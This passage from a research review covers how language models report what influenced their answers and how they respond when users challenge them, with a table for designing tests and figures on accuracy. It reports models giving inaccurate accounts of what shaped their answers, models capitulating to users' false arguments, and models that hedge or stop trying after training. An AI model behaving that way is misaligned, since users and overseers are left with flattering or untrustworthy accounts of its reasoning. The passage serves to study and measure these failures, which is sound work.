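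Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on their own replies, changing only the last line so that it matched the result of the removal test. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86. It mentioned none of the influential suggestions before training and 86% of them afterwards, although it also credited 14% of those that hadn't mattered, up from 1%. When they instead trained the model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning, it did so fairly well there (0.74), but its final line, which is what users see, stayed at chance (0.50).

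The training taught the model to report what influenced it but did not reduce the influence. When given a wrong suggestion, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 59% of the time before training and 57% afterwards. The skill carried over to some kinds of information the model hadn't practised on, such as claims of expertise, but hardly at all to notes in the system prompt. A model that had practised only on user suggestions got worse at reporting the influence of tools, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Overall, the trained model's reports were still wrong about one time in six, and a user may put too much trust in a report of "none".

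Zhou and colleagues didn't apply this to a model's own earlier answers, but the removal test is nearly the same as hiding the first answer in the latitude experiment. If a model learned to write "I would not have given this answer without my earlier reply," its user would know that the model was standing by its claim without having confirmed it.

### Detecting capitulation and needless doubt

Any training that rewards a model for changing its mind may teach it to do so too readily. The model could also keep its answers but hedge about all of them, or stop trying, as Wu and colleagues' models did more often after training on "incapable" reactions. A test set has to include cases where each of these habits lowers the score.

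| First answer | What the user adds | Good response | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | "Are you sure?" | Keep the answer and the confidence | Capitulation or needless doubt |
| Right | A false argument against it | Keep the answer | Capitulation |
| Right | A sound argument for it | Keep the answer, with more confidence | Reflexive disagreement |
| Wrong | A sound argument against it | Correct the answer | Doubling down |

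The test must record confidence as well as answers to detect needless doubt. It should also measure accuracy before any challenge, because training models only to resist challenges also lowered that accuracy.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) scores sycophancy (adopting a user's unsupported wrong answer) separately from stubbornness (keeping an answer that a supplied passage contradicts), and also tests user pressure and contradicting passages together. However, it uses only questions that the model answers correctly at first, so it doesn't measure whether models correct real mistakes. The contradicting passages are also deliberately false, so a model that kept the true answer because it recognised a passage as false would count as stubborn.

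*Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both the right answers a model abandons and the wrong ones it corrects, and finds that the balance depends on how much the model may write before it answers again. Even a challenge that adds no information can be useful feedback if the model has room to reason. A model that passes with long replies may fail when a product limits it to short ones, so tests should cover both.

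The mix of right and wrong first answers matters as much as it does for prompts. Llama-3.1-70B kept 80.4% of its right answers and corrected 68.7% of its wrong ones after balanced training. If 90% of the answers that people argued with were right, its accuracy after the arguments would be:

0.9 × 80.4% + 0.1 × 68.7% ≈ 79%

The trained model would have done better to ignore every objection and stay at 90% accuracy. At these rates, listening to objections improves accuracy only if fewer than about 78% of the disputed answers are right, or about 57% for the untrained model. People probably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, which would favour listening, but a test set that is half right and half wrong can't be used to measure how often they object to each.
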